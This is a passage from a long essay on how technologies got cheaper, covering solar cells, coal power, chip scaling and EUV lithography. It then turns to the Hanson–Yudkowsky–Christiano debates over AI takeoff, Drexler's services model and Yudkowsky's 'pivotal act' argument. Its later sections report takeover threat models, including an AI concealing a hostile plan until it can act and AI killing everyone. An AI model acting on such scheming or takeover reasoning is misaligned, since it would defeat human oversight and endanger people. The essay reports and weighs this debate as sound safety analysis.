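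The totals also hide changes in what drove the cost decline. About 89% of the decline in dollars occurred before 2001, so shares for the whole period mostly reflect those years. After that, the largest cause was bigger factories. That result depends on an assumption about how quickly plant costs fall with size, which was derived from one comparison of two plants, published in 1997, and then applied to much larger ones. If the savings tapered off as plants grew, the 36% attributed to plant size is too high.

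#### Research, scale or learning by doing?

Higher yield might come from workers who noticed why cells were breaking or from a research team that designed a better process. A cost equation cannot separate these causes, so Kavlak and colleagues also classified the changes by broader mechanism.

Public and private research and development together ranked as the most important over the whole period. Economies of scale became much more important after 2001, approaching research. Learning by doing contributed less than either. An earlier study by Nemet, covering the 1970s to the early 2000s, also found that learning by doing played a limited part. But the classification depends on judgment about where each change came from, and many changes surely had more than one source.

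Kavlak and colleagues nevertheless attribute a large share of the decline to policies that expanded the market, because growing sales paid for private research and justified bigger plants. A solar experience curve may therefore describe a real effect of production on cost, even though most of that effect is not the learning implied by its popular name, the learning curve.

Over 32 years, a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency is about 2% a year, and a 6.3-fold saving in silicon is a little under 6% a year. One would expect these rates from many modest improvements, but they don't show how small the individual steps were, because each variable in the equation combines an unknown number of separate changes. Efficiency alone depends on the cell's voltage, its current and how well it delivers the two together, and any of these could rise because of a cleaner production line or a new kind of cell. The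 breakdown is good evidence that the cost decline had many sources, but much weaker evidence that a competent engineer could have found each of them.

### Why coal power stopped getting cheaper

The cost of coal-fired electricity stopped falling when such gains ran out. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* breaks down its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006. Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of generating a kilowatt-hour fell by 90%, from about 30 cents to 3 cents in 2006 money. By 2006 it had risen by 57%.

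Better thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity, accounted for 55% of the long decline. The first plants managed less than 3%. Hotter steam, higher pressures and better parts raised the average more than tenfold in about 80 years. Another 26% came from running plants for more of the time, once people used electricity for more than lighting the streets. Cheaper construction contributed 12%, and cheaper operation and maintenance 11%. (Small changes in the other direction bring the total back to 100%.)

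The two largest sources of cost decline both had limits. A plant cannot run for more than 24 hours a day, and efficiency stopped rising around 1960, at 32 to 34%. The steam cycle in a typical modern design can convert at most about 46% of the heat into work. Losses in the boiler, turbine, generator and pumps reduce that to about 32%. Eliminating all of these losses would raise efficiency only 1.4-fold. Raising the 46% limit requires hotter steam at higher pressure, which needs more expensive materials and brings diminishing gains.

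Physics only partly explains why the average efficiency of American plants stalled. Some American plants reached 40% in the 1960s, and the average in Europe and Japan kept rising after the American average stopped. American utilities probably stopped pursuing higher efficiency when the coal it would save was no longer worth the extra cost of the plant.

Once efficiency stalled, the cost of fuel followed the price of coal, which had fluctuated for 130 years with no long-term trend. Engineers can reduce the coal burned per kilowatt-hour, but they have little control over the price of a traded commodity. Between 1968 and 1978, the rise in coal prices alone increased the cost of generation by 64%. Prices later came back down, but the price of coal still sets a minimum cost for coal power that no improvement in the plant can remove. In the search models, the component that is hardest to improve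 eventually makes up most of the cost, and in coal power that component was the coal itself, which no one at the plant could redesign.

Construction costs explain most of the lasting increase in generating costs, accounting for 88% of the rise up to 2006. They had fallen for decades, then doubled between 1970 and 1987. New laws required plants to emit less pollution, but by one estimate sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%, far too little to explain the doubling. Builders also went back to smaller units, took longer to finish them and became less productive, but a sizeable part of the increase remains unexplained.

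Some of that increase paid for cleaner air, which the cost of a kilowatt-hour does not measure. Unit cost counts a scrubber only as an expense, so it makes coal plants after 1970 look worse than they were. Measuring the Liberty ships by labour hours had the opposite effect, because it ignored cracks in the hull. Ford's prices broke from the curve in the same way as coal's, but much earlier. The price of the Model T followed Wright's law closely for as long as Ford kept making the same car, and then the company replaced it with better models that cost more.

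## The rising effort behind chip progress, 2005–2026

Coal plants stopped getting cheaper when their main sources of savings ran out. Chipmakers lost one of their main sources of savings when Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, but they kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for at least another decade. They found several partial substitutes and spent far more on research than chipmakers had in the 1970s.

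### Why shrinking stopped keeping chips cool

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still leaks through because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to drop by at least 60 millivolts to cut this leakage tenfold, however small the transistor is. A transistor with a threshold of 0.2 volts can therefore leak up to about 2,000 times as much when off as one with a threshold of 0.4 volts. This leakage kept the threshold from falling further, and because the supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for fast switching, it couldn't keep falling either.

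The Shape of Code puts the practical minimum for the supply voltage at about 1 volt. The other limit was the insulator under the gate, which Dennard's rule makes thinner as the transistor shrinks. Once the insulator was less than about seven atoms thick, a significant current leaked through it.

At a fixed voltage, shrinking a chip's transistors makes the chip hotter. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k, the capacitance and the energy per switch both fall by k, but k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. At the same clock speed, each square centimetre therefore gives off k times as much heat. If the clock also runs k times faster, it gives off k² times as much, so halving the area of each transistor doubles the heat.

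Designers had been raising clock speeds faster than the transistors sped up, so processors were already running hot when the voltage stopped falling. Horowitz (2014) estimates that a desktop computer can get rid of only about 100 watts of heat with a fan quiet enough for an office.

### The substitutes

In 2007 chipmakers began to replace the silicon oxide insulator with hafnium oxide, which gives the gate as much control as a much thinner layer of silicon oxide would. They also changed the transistor's shape. In 2012 Intel began selling chips in which the current flows through an upright fin with the gate on three sides. The newest designs use thin horizontal sheets that the gate surrounds completely. This lets the gate shut off the current more fully, so engineers can lower the voltage a little further.

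Processor designers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Horowitz notes that the industry began measuring performance by total throughput, which kept rising as designers added cores. Someone running a single program gained less. If only 90% of a program's work can be divided among cores, eight cores run it only 4.7 times as fast as one, and no number of cores can make it ten times as fast.

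Specialized processors, such as graphics processors and AI chips, also save energy by applying one instruction to many numbers at once. This spreads the overhead of fetching the instruction and moving the data, which takes most of the energy an ordinary processor uses for a simple addition. As with yield, the gain has a limit, because the savings cannot exceed the overhead.

Manufacturers also began to build large processors from several smaller dies, placed side by side or stacked. If a fab has 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives a yield of 45% for 8 cm² dies and 82% for 2 cm² dies. A manufacturer that tests the small dies first and joins four good ones therefore wastes much less silicon. Joining them can also fail, but if each attachment works 99% of the time, 79% of the silicon still ends up in working processors.

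None of these methods improved everything at once the way shrinking transistors had. Extra cores do little for a program that cannot be split among them, and joining dies saves money without making any transistor faster. Engineers now had to work on several problems to get gains that had once come from shrinking alone.

### Eighteen times the research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known estimate of how much harder chip progress became. It found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

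Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017 working paper) estimated the number of those researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the average income of men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although firms also spent some of it on machines and materials. Dividing by income keeps rising salaries from being counted as rising effort. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that salaries explain only a small part of the increase.

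Bloom and his co-authors measured research output as the growth rate of the number of transistors on a chip, which they assumed was a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Research effort grew by about 6.8% a year over the same period. Because they assumed constant output, output per researcher fell by the same factor that effort rose, 18.

The 18-fold rise in research effort was spread over nearly 22 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. The number of transistors grew more than a million-fold in that time.

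The same figures give the returns to research, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When both grow steadily, this is one growth rate divided by the other. For chips it is 35/6.8, or about 5. The working paper also covers crops and the American economy as a whole:

| | Yearly fall in output per researcher | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|
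| Chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 5 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 0.1–0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 0.1–0.2 |

Output per researcher fell at broadly similar rates in all four cases, but doubling research effort produced far more progress in chips than in the other three. Chips also did much better than the random search in Muth's simple model, where doubling the number of trials only halves the cost.

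The growing effort still mattered a great deal. In the equation that Bloom and his co-authors use, research effort held at its 1971 level would have produced about ten doublings by 2014 instead of nearly 22. Chips would have become about a thousand times denser rather than about three million times. This calculation assumes that research effort caused the progress and that the equation would have held at much lower spending.

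### Objections to the measure

The main critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, begins with how Bloom and his co-authors define an idea, as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, researchers' productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that chips had, by its count, already become 32 million times denser, and that there is no reason the next doubling should take only as much work as the first.

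In their reply to Guzey, Bloom and his co-authors accept that ideas have no natural unit. They claim that exponential growth has become harder to achieve, whatever counts as an idea. That claim is more useful for studying experience curves, which measure improvement in percentages. But the 18-fold figure does not show whether a typical engineering problem became harder, because engineers in 2014 may simply have had to solve more problems for each doubling.

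Guzey and colleagues also question which research counts. By 2010, 8% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, down from 75% in 1970. When Bloom and his co-authors weighted each firm's spending by its share of such patents, their estimate of the increase in effort fell from 18-fold to 8-fold. Other reasonable choices gave 11-fold and 26-fold. Intel's own spending rose 347-fold, mostly because it grew from a small company, with 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, into a large one.

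Guzey and colleagues then show how further assumptions could remove the rest of the increase. If half of semiconductor research now goes to products such as solar cells and sensors, the 8-fold increase becomes 4-fold. If the best engineers have also left for software companies, and the typical chip researcher is only a quarter as productive as before, no increase remains. Guzey and colleagues argue that the 18-fold figure is less secure than it looks, though they do not believe that effort actually stayed constant.

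The assumption about talent matters most and is the hardest to check. Bloom and his co-authors say their measure already allows for talent, because less talented researchers earn less and therefore count for less. The critics answer that pay varies much less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. The critics are probably right about pay, but that does not show that chip researchers became four times less productive. A roughly 8-fold increase in research effort seems a reasonable low estimate. It would also put the returns to research at about 7, so the critics' corrections make chip research look more rewarding.

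Measuring output by transistor counts could bias the result the other way, by understating the fall in output per researcher. Transistor counts kept rising after 2005 while single-core speed largely stalled, so a measure based on speed would show a larger fall. Nintil describes the method as taking an optimistic view of progress and working out what it took to achieve.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising, and that the link between patents and productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after they accounted for patents declined. These results suggest that a firm can have plenty of new ideas and still grow more slowly, but they do not prove that good ideas are as easy to find as before, because a patent can cover a trivial change.

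### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Much of the research went into one machine, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. By the 1980s chip engineers knew that the wavelength of ordinary ultraviolet light would eventually be too long for the patterns they wanted to print. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the lasers that fabs were using by the mid-2000s. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of the light at each reflection, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections.

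The source therefore has to be very bright. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes the method engineers eventually settled on. The machine releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, each about 30 micrometres wide. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disk, and a stronger pulse turns the disk into a plasma that emits the light.

#### Thirty years of doubt

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first research on the technique to 1981. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented images he had made with extreme ultraviolet light, and his audience did not believe them. That year, American reviewers rejected a Bell Labs proposal partly because they thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres, but fabs were printing smaller ones within twenty years.

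The US Department of Energy paid for a national research program in the mid-1990s and then cut the funding. Intel stepped in, and in 1997 it and its partners committed $250 million to the government laboratories doing the work. That year, an industry task force ranked three other technologies, which used X-rays, electrons and ions, ahead of EUV. Companies had already invested heavily in some of them, but none became a standard way of mass-producing chips.

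The Dutch company ASML, now the only maker of EUV machines, started its own program in 1997 and shipped two prototypes in 2006. They could print patterns, but too slowly to be worth using. Speed mattered because a machine's price is spread over the wafers it prints. If a machine costs $120 million, lasts five years and runs 80% of the time, its price works out to about $340 per wafer for each layer printed at 10 wafers an hour, and $27 at 125 wafers an hour.

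Speed depended mainly on the light source, which fell years behind schedule. In 2005 one conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." ASML began to run short of money, and in 2012 its three largest customers agreed to help in return for shares in the company. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC committed $1 billion each.

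*Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), ASML's own account, describes the problems that remained. Many ordinary materials give off gas in a vacuum, so engineers had to find other materials and new ways to clean them. The light source eventually reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers also had to adapt their masks, resists and design software to the new machine, and a change in one often required changes in the others. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, though ASML's head of technology had once expected volume production in 2006.

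#### A large bet or a run of small steps?

While EUV was delayed, engineers kept improving the older machines. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture to 1.35, and printed dense layers in several exposures. These improvements made EUV less urgent, but each new generation of chips needed more steps. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines and nine with EUV. If each step ruined 0.5% of the chips, 34 steps would leave 84% of them working and nine would leave 96%.

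No series of small changes could have turned the older machine into an EUV machine. A machine with EUV light and glass lenses cannot print anything, and neither can one with mirrors but no vacuum. In terms of the search models, the light source, optics, mask and resist formed one large cluster that had to change together. EUV was also a major change by Hollander's definition, since skilled people did not think it would be easy to develop, and many thought it was impossible.

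Incremental work made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography practical, but ASML had almost no EUV machines to sell until the light source was bright enough. Intel and the other backers paid for years of improvements to a machine that was not yet useful, as Houdry's backers had done for his cracking process.

EUV required both a large bet and the incremental work that later made it practical. An engineer in 2001 who always chose the most promising modest improvement would have kept refining the older machines, and for more than fifteen years that would have been the better choice for making chips. An AI limited to such steps could have done much of the work on vacuum materials, resists and perhaps the light source, but only after somebody else had decided to fund a technology that experts ranked fourth.

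### What "3 nm" means

By 2025, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*, chipmakers marketed their smallest chips as "3 nanometre". The number is only a label, as neighbouring gates in a typical 3 nm process are more than 40 nanometres apart and the closest wires are more than 20 nanometres apart.

Until about the 1990s, a process name roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate or half the distance between neighbouring wires. Each new generation was supposed to double transistor density, which meant shrinking both length and width to about 0.7 times their previous size, so the number in the name shrank by the same factor. Chipmakers kept using this sequence after the dimensions stopped following it. TSMC's 16 nm process had new transistors but kept the wiring of its 20 nm process. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", arguing that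 it was comparable to what competitors sold as 7 nm.

Process names such as "5 nm" are an example of Goodhart's law. Customers used them as a quick guide to how advanced a process was, so companies had a reason to choose smaller numbers whether or not the transistors had shrunk to match. A chart of these names over time would show smooth progress because marketing departments chose the numbers. Transistors per square millimetre is a better measure, though it varies with the kind of circuit. When TSMC moved from 5 nm to 3 nm, for example, logic became much denser, while the memory cells built into processors hardly shrank.

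### Costs and prices in 2026

TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm generation in late 2025, and Intel and Samsung have introduced competing processes. The newest EUV lithography machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, they can print features of 8 nanometres and are meant for logic chips starting with the generation sold as 2 nm. In 2022 Hofman reported that ASML expected chipmakers to use the machines in volume production in 2025. ASML now gives the date as 2025–2026.

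EUV machines have become much more expensive. ASML and its rival Nikon quoted $15 to $20 million for one in 2001. The first cost $120 million in 2010, and VerWey gives a reported price of $350 million for 2023. Whole plants have also become more expensive. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

Expensive equipment doesn't necessarily make transistors more expensive. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process raises the cost of a wafer by 50% and fits 60% more working transistors on it, each transistor becomes about 6% cheaper, but if it fits only 40% more, each becomes about 7% more expensive. The change in cost per transistor has become this small partly because wafers cost so much more and some circuits barely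 shrink. Chipmakers rarely publish these costs, so outsiders estimate them from wafer prices and disagree about whether the cost per transistor is still falling.

Prices are an even poorer guide during a shortage. Memory prices rose sharply from late 2025 because the companies building AI data centres wanted more memory than the industry could make. Manufacturers also shifted production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, which takes more silicon per bit and so left less capacity for ordinary memory. Capacity could not grow quickly because a new fab takes years to build.

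A memory chip that costs $3 to make might sell for $4 in a normal year and $10 in a shortage. If engineers cut the cost to $2.80 in the meantime, the process has improved by 7% while the price has risen by 150%. An experience curve drawn from prices would show the technology getting worse. In a glut, manufacturers sell near or below cost, and the curve shows more progress than their engineers have made. For this reason, Irwin and Klenow had to estimate and remove each firm's markup when they studied memory chips in the 1990s. Working bits per wafer and the cost of processing each wafer would show more directly whether manufacturing had improved.

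## The dispute over what weak AI systems could build, 2008–2022

Chips, rayon and gasoline became cheaper mostly through work that competent engineers could do, and partly through occasional inventions that most engineers could not have made. AI safety researchers disagree about whether AI will develop this way, and about whether AI systems limited to the work of competent engineers could ever accomplish enough to matter.

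The best-known opponents are Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who were already arguing in 1998. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) quotes Hanson's remark that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson thought this was plainly false and concluded that AI depends on many little insights that take years to absorb. Yudkowsky replied with a report of new biology research that challenged the idea that evolution consists of many tiny mutations.

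Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a fast, local jump in ability, in which one AI improves itself until it is far ahead of everything else. Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours by "fast", according to the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He expected such an AI to produce inventions that would take humans decades.

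### Hanson's case for many small insights

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving tools. It uses each improved tool to improve the others, and it keeps the results to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that people who fear a self-improving AI are imagining much the same plan.

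The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 the team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the tools had not made his team exceptionally productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

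Hanson (2011) made the argument more generally in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations, and that the rarer, wide-ranging ones usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it would be about as wide-ranging as an innovation can be. He expected advanced AI to get its abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power, with better general designs adding relatively little.

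The histories of rayon and oil cracking support the first part of this argument, but they also show that later steps can all depend on earlier ones that contributed only a small share of the value.

Hanson expected AI to change the world quickly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later forecast that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, could double every few months or faster. He expected the change to spread across many companies and systems, because a single innovation is usually tiny compared with the whole economy.

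### Yudkowsky's case for a break with the past

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team was a poor comparison because their tools had left their brains unchanged. In his account, natural selection improved animals for hundreds of millions of years while hardly changing itself, and human brains then produced science and technology while staying much the same. He therefore took Moore's law and similar curves to show what an improver of roughly constant ability can achieve. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would also get better at making improvements.

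He illustrated the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year receives y = m·t after t years, a straight line. If the investor buys more bonds with it, the growth depends on the amount already accumulated:

dy/dt = m·y

The solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky did not believe such equations could describe a real self-improving AI, which he expected to either stall or explode. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, might make itself 50% faster by optimizing its own code, but only once. Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. An AI with enough further improvements within reach would rapidly surpass human ability. He thought that only an exact and unlikely law of diminishing returns would produce growth at a pace people could follow.

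The range of growth between stalling and exploding is wider than Yudkowsky suggested. Suppose that an AI's ability y starts at 1 and grows at a rate of y^a. If a is 1, growth is exponential, and y reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. If a is 1.5, y becomes infinite after two units. But if a is 0.5, y is (1 + t/2)² at time t, which reaches only 36 after ten units and keeps growing without stalling or exploding. Any value of a between 0 and 1 gives this kind of growth, so his conclusion depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

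He looked to evolution for evidence about this. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, yet people build things that no chimpanzee could. He inferred that better brain designs had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. Hanson credited culture instead. He argued that humans pulled ahead because language let them share insights and accumulate small improvements across generations, and that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it.

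Yudkowsky also said of Moore's law that "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once the improving computers were doing the research. Engineers had used computers to design better computers for decades, and the number of transistors on a chip still grew at a steady rate, even as research effort rose. That feedback loop was evidently too weak to cause an explosion, but it did not include the engineers' own thinking, which Yudkowsky expected AI to change.

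They also disagreed about the size of the jump. Hanson estimated that an AI would need to become more than 20 orders of magnitude more capable to go from insignificance to taking over the world, supposedly in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that developers would first need some years to bring the AI to a critical point, and that two to six orders of magnitude would then take it to molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. That increase is about 7 to 20 doublings, or 7 to 20 years at the yearly doubling Moore forecast in 1965. Yudkowsky added that his argument would still hold if the process took two years.

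In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute as a set of open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

### What would change their minds?

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and soon surpassed all earlier players. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side and noted that this sudden gain had not even required self-improvement. Hanson answered that one big jump, like one big earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how such events vary in size, though two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

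In 2018 Hanson suggested using citations to test whether a few big advances dominate progress in machine learning more than in other sciences. If they do, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. He expected to find no such difference. But he acknowledged that citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field, in which case the top paper would collect the same share whether its advance was large or small.

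Hanson has continued to defend his position. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his 2022 argument that machine learning systems have similar abilities and improve gradually, so a sudden takeover would require unusually "lumpy" innovation. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he again stressed how much the foom scenario assumes, since the AI has to find a method of self-improvement that is far faster than any before it, works for a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working over many orders of magnitude.

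*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores both men's predictions and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred small ways, much as Hanson would have expected. But Hanson had also thought well of Cyc, a project in which people entered everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent system should be able to learn such things for itself. Language models contain a vast amount of knowledge, as Hanson predicted, but they learned it from text with a fairly simple general method.

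### Counting sudden jumps in technology

Hanson told AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his view. The group had been collecting such examples from the history of technology. By 2020 it had examined 37 trends, looking for abrupt jumps from the earlier path. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate.

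Ten events each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives. A ceramic discovered in 1987 could conduct electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any earlier material. The other events included the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge.

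Large jumps therefore do happen, but the count does not show how often. The researchers wanted to study jumps, so they favoured trends that were likely to contain them. A random sample of technologies would presumably contain fewer.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate also makes them easier to find in slow trends. If a measure improves by 1% a year, a century of progress multiplies it by only 2.7. If it doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did, a century brings 50 doublings, or a factor of about 10^15, which no single invention could plausibly deliver. AI has also improved quickly, so an advance could transform the world and still fall far short of a century's progress.

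A sudden jump also doesn't require a brilliant idea, and can come from competent engineers with an unusually large budget. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest span, largely because somebody paid for a much bigger suspension bridge. Chips, by contrast, improved along a smooth curve that included major inventions. Some jumps also had little immediate effect. The *Great Eastern* was several times larger than any earlier ship but lost money carrying passengers, and the first Atlantic cable stopped working within weeks.

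### From bridges to AI

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano treated the rarity of such jumps as evidence about AI. He and Yudkowsky argued about this online in September 2021, joined by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman and by Rob Bensinger of MIRI.

Christiano expected progress to be gradual but still dramatic, with the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought growth might well stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. If Christiano is right, AI systems well short of the most powerful ones will do much of the world's work for several years, a period that may never come if Yudkowsky is right.

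Bensinger questioned whether other technologies were relevant at all. The dispute was partly about whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science at a human level on affordable computers. He considered this a fact about computation, and could not see why the lengths of bridges or the sizes of ships would be evidence about it.

Shulman replied that past inventions show how useful ideas are distributed. When thousands of people work on a technology, their contributions tend to average out, as they have in computer science. He already expected AI to speed up AI research enormously. He gave a low probability to a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment because it would be a "separate, additional miracle".

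Cotra thought the choice of measure explained part of the disagreement. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, the height airplanes could reach jumped from zero, but few people had been trying to raise it. Many people were trying to make travel cheaper, and airplanes affected that only after decades of investment. Christiano believed that AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight, perhaps with AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and was in the long period of improvement that follows. Yudkowsky believed that the equivalent for general AI was still to come, and that nobody in 1902 could have predicted the Wrights' success from trends in travel.

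He also denied that gradual technical progress implies gradual effects. Christiano had argued that a slightly weaker AI would come before an extremely powerful one and would affect the world nearly as much. But chimpanzees share most of our brain's machinery and have far less than a tenth of our impact. An AI that could hide only 95% of a hostile plan would have good reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it might act. Regulators could also keep moderately useful systems out of much of the economy.

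Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies pay developers to make AI useful at every stage. This is a good reason to expect gradual progress in abilities that customers want. It applies less well to the ability to deceive, which nobody is deliberately improving and few people can measure.

Christiano expected jumps mostly where a small group enters an area that few others have worked on, and he expected them to shrink as a field grows. He said that within a few years, he would be surprised if one clever idea improved AI as much as quadrupling the computing power.

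He then compared this rule with the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. According to figures he took from the original paper, the transformer needed about 100 times less computation than earlier systems to learn English–German translation, and about 10 times less for English–French. He said the size of the gain surprised him and counted it as evidence against his view, but he still predicted that later gains would be smaller. Yudkowsky expected more advances as large as the transformer. He doubted that developers could reach human-level AI just by enlarging existing systems, and thought they would need at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four.

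Christiano's rule also has a weakness, because people can define a field broadly or narrowly. Few people were working on powered airplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any jump, somebody can define the field so narrowly that the successful group was almost alone in it. People can use the rule to make real predictions only if they agree in advance on what the field is.

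Both men believed their views fitted recent progress, which made it hard to find anything to bet on. Later that year, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, because he had thought it at least twice as likely as Christiano had. It does not settle whether AI advances in jumps, because a fast but steady trend could also have produced these scores.

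### Drexler's services

If AI progress comes from many contributors, the most capable AI might not be a single system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued this in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He began with the separate tasks people already do to improve AI, which include proposing designs, gathering data, writing code, and training and testing models. Software can take over more and more of these tasks. Better AI then automates further tasks, so progress speeds up. This resembles the feedback loop that worried Yudkowsky, but it runs through the whole research process, so no individual system has to rewrite itself.

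Drexler calls the components services. A service produces a particular kind of result with limited time and resources. A translation service could surpass every human translator without having any plans for the world beyond the document. Other services could develop new services on request. The collection could then learn to do anything people wanted, even though no part of it pursued long-term goals of its own.

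The chip industry's roadmap worked in a somewhat similar way, since it divided each new generation of chips into limited tasks for separate suppliers.

Drexler accepted that people could misuse these services or build powerful agents anyway, but he claimed that great ability does not require such an agent. Critics answer that competition will favour agents, because a company that lets an AI act on its own does not have to wait for people to approve each step. Somebody also has to divide a large project into tasks and decide what to do when the results conflict. Committees of engineers did this for the chip roadmap. An AI that took over their job would need to understand the whole project and pursue its goals for years, which would make it much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

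### Why Yudkowsky thought weak systems were not enough

Yudkowsky rejected this kind of hope in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which used the same demanding standard as the MIRI essay on the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He argued that once several groups can build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, it is not enough for one careful group to build a safe one, because a careless group will soon build a dangerous one. The careful group has to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stops all the others. He gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the processors used to train AI, to show how powerful the act would have to be, but he did not propose doing this.

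Yudkowsky thought no weak act could achieve this. The AI would have to be limited enough to be safe without special precautions, yet able to stop every other AI project in the world. The act would also have to be impossible without AI, or people could do it now. He wrote that nobody had found such an act despite looking, and that there was no reason to think one existed.

One might instead train an AI on millions of small, safe tasks and then give it a large one. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would still have to do the large task without practice, since nobody can let it fail a thousand times at building nanotechnology. To succeed, its abilities would have to extend far beyond its training, and its good behaviour would have to extend just as far, into an untested situation where it could do enormous harm. He expected abilities to carry over more readily than good behaviour.

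For example, an AI might design a million shelf brackets, with engineers correcting it whenever one breaks. It might learn enough about forces and materials to design a suspension bridge, but since all the corrections were about brackets, the engineers would have little reason to trust its judgment about which risks are acceptable in a bridge.

### Christiano's reply

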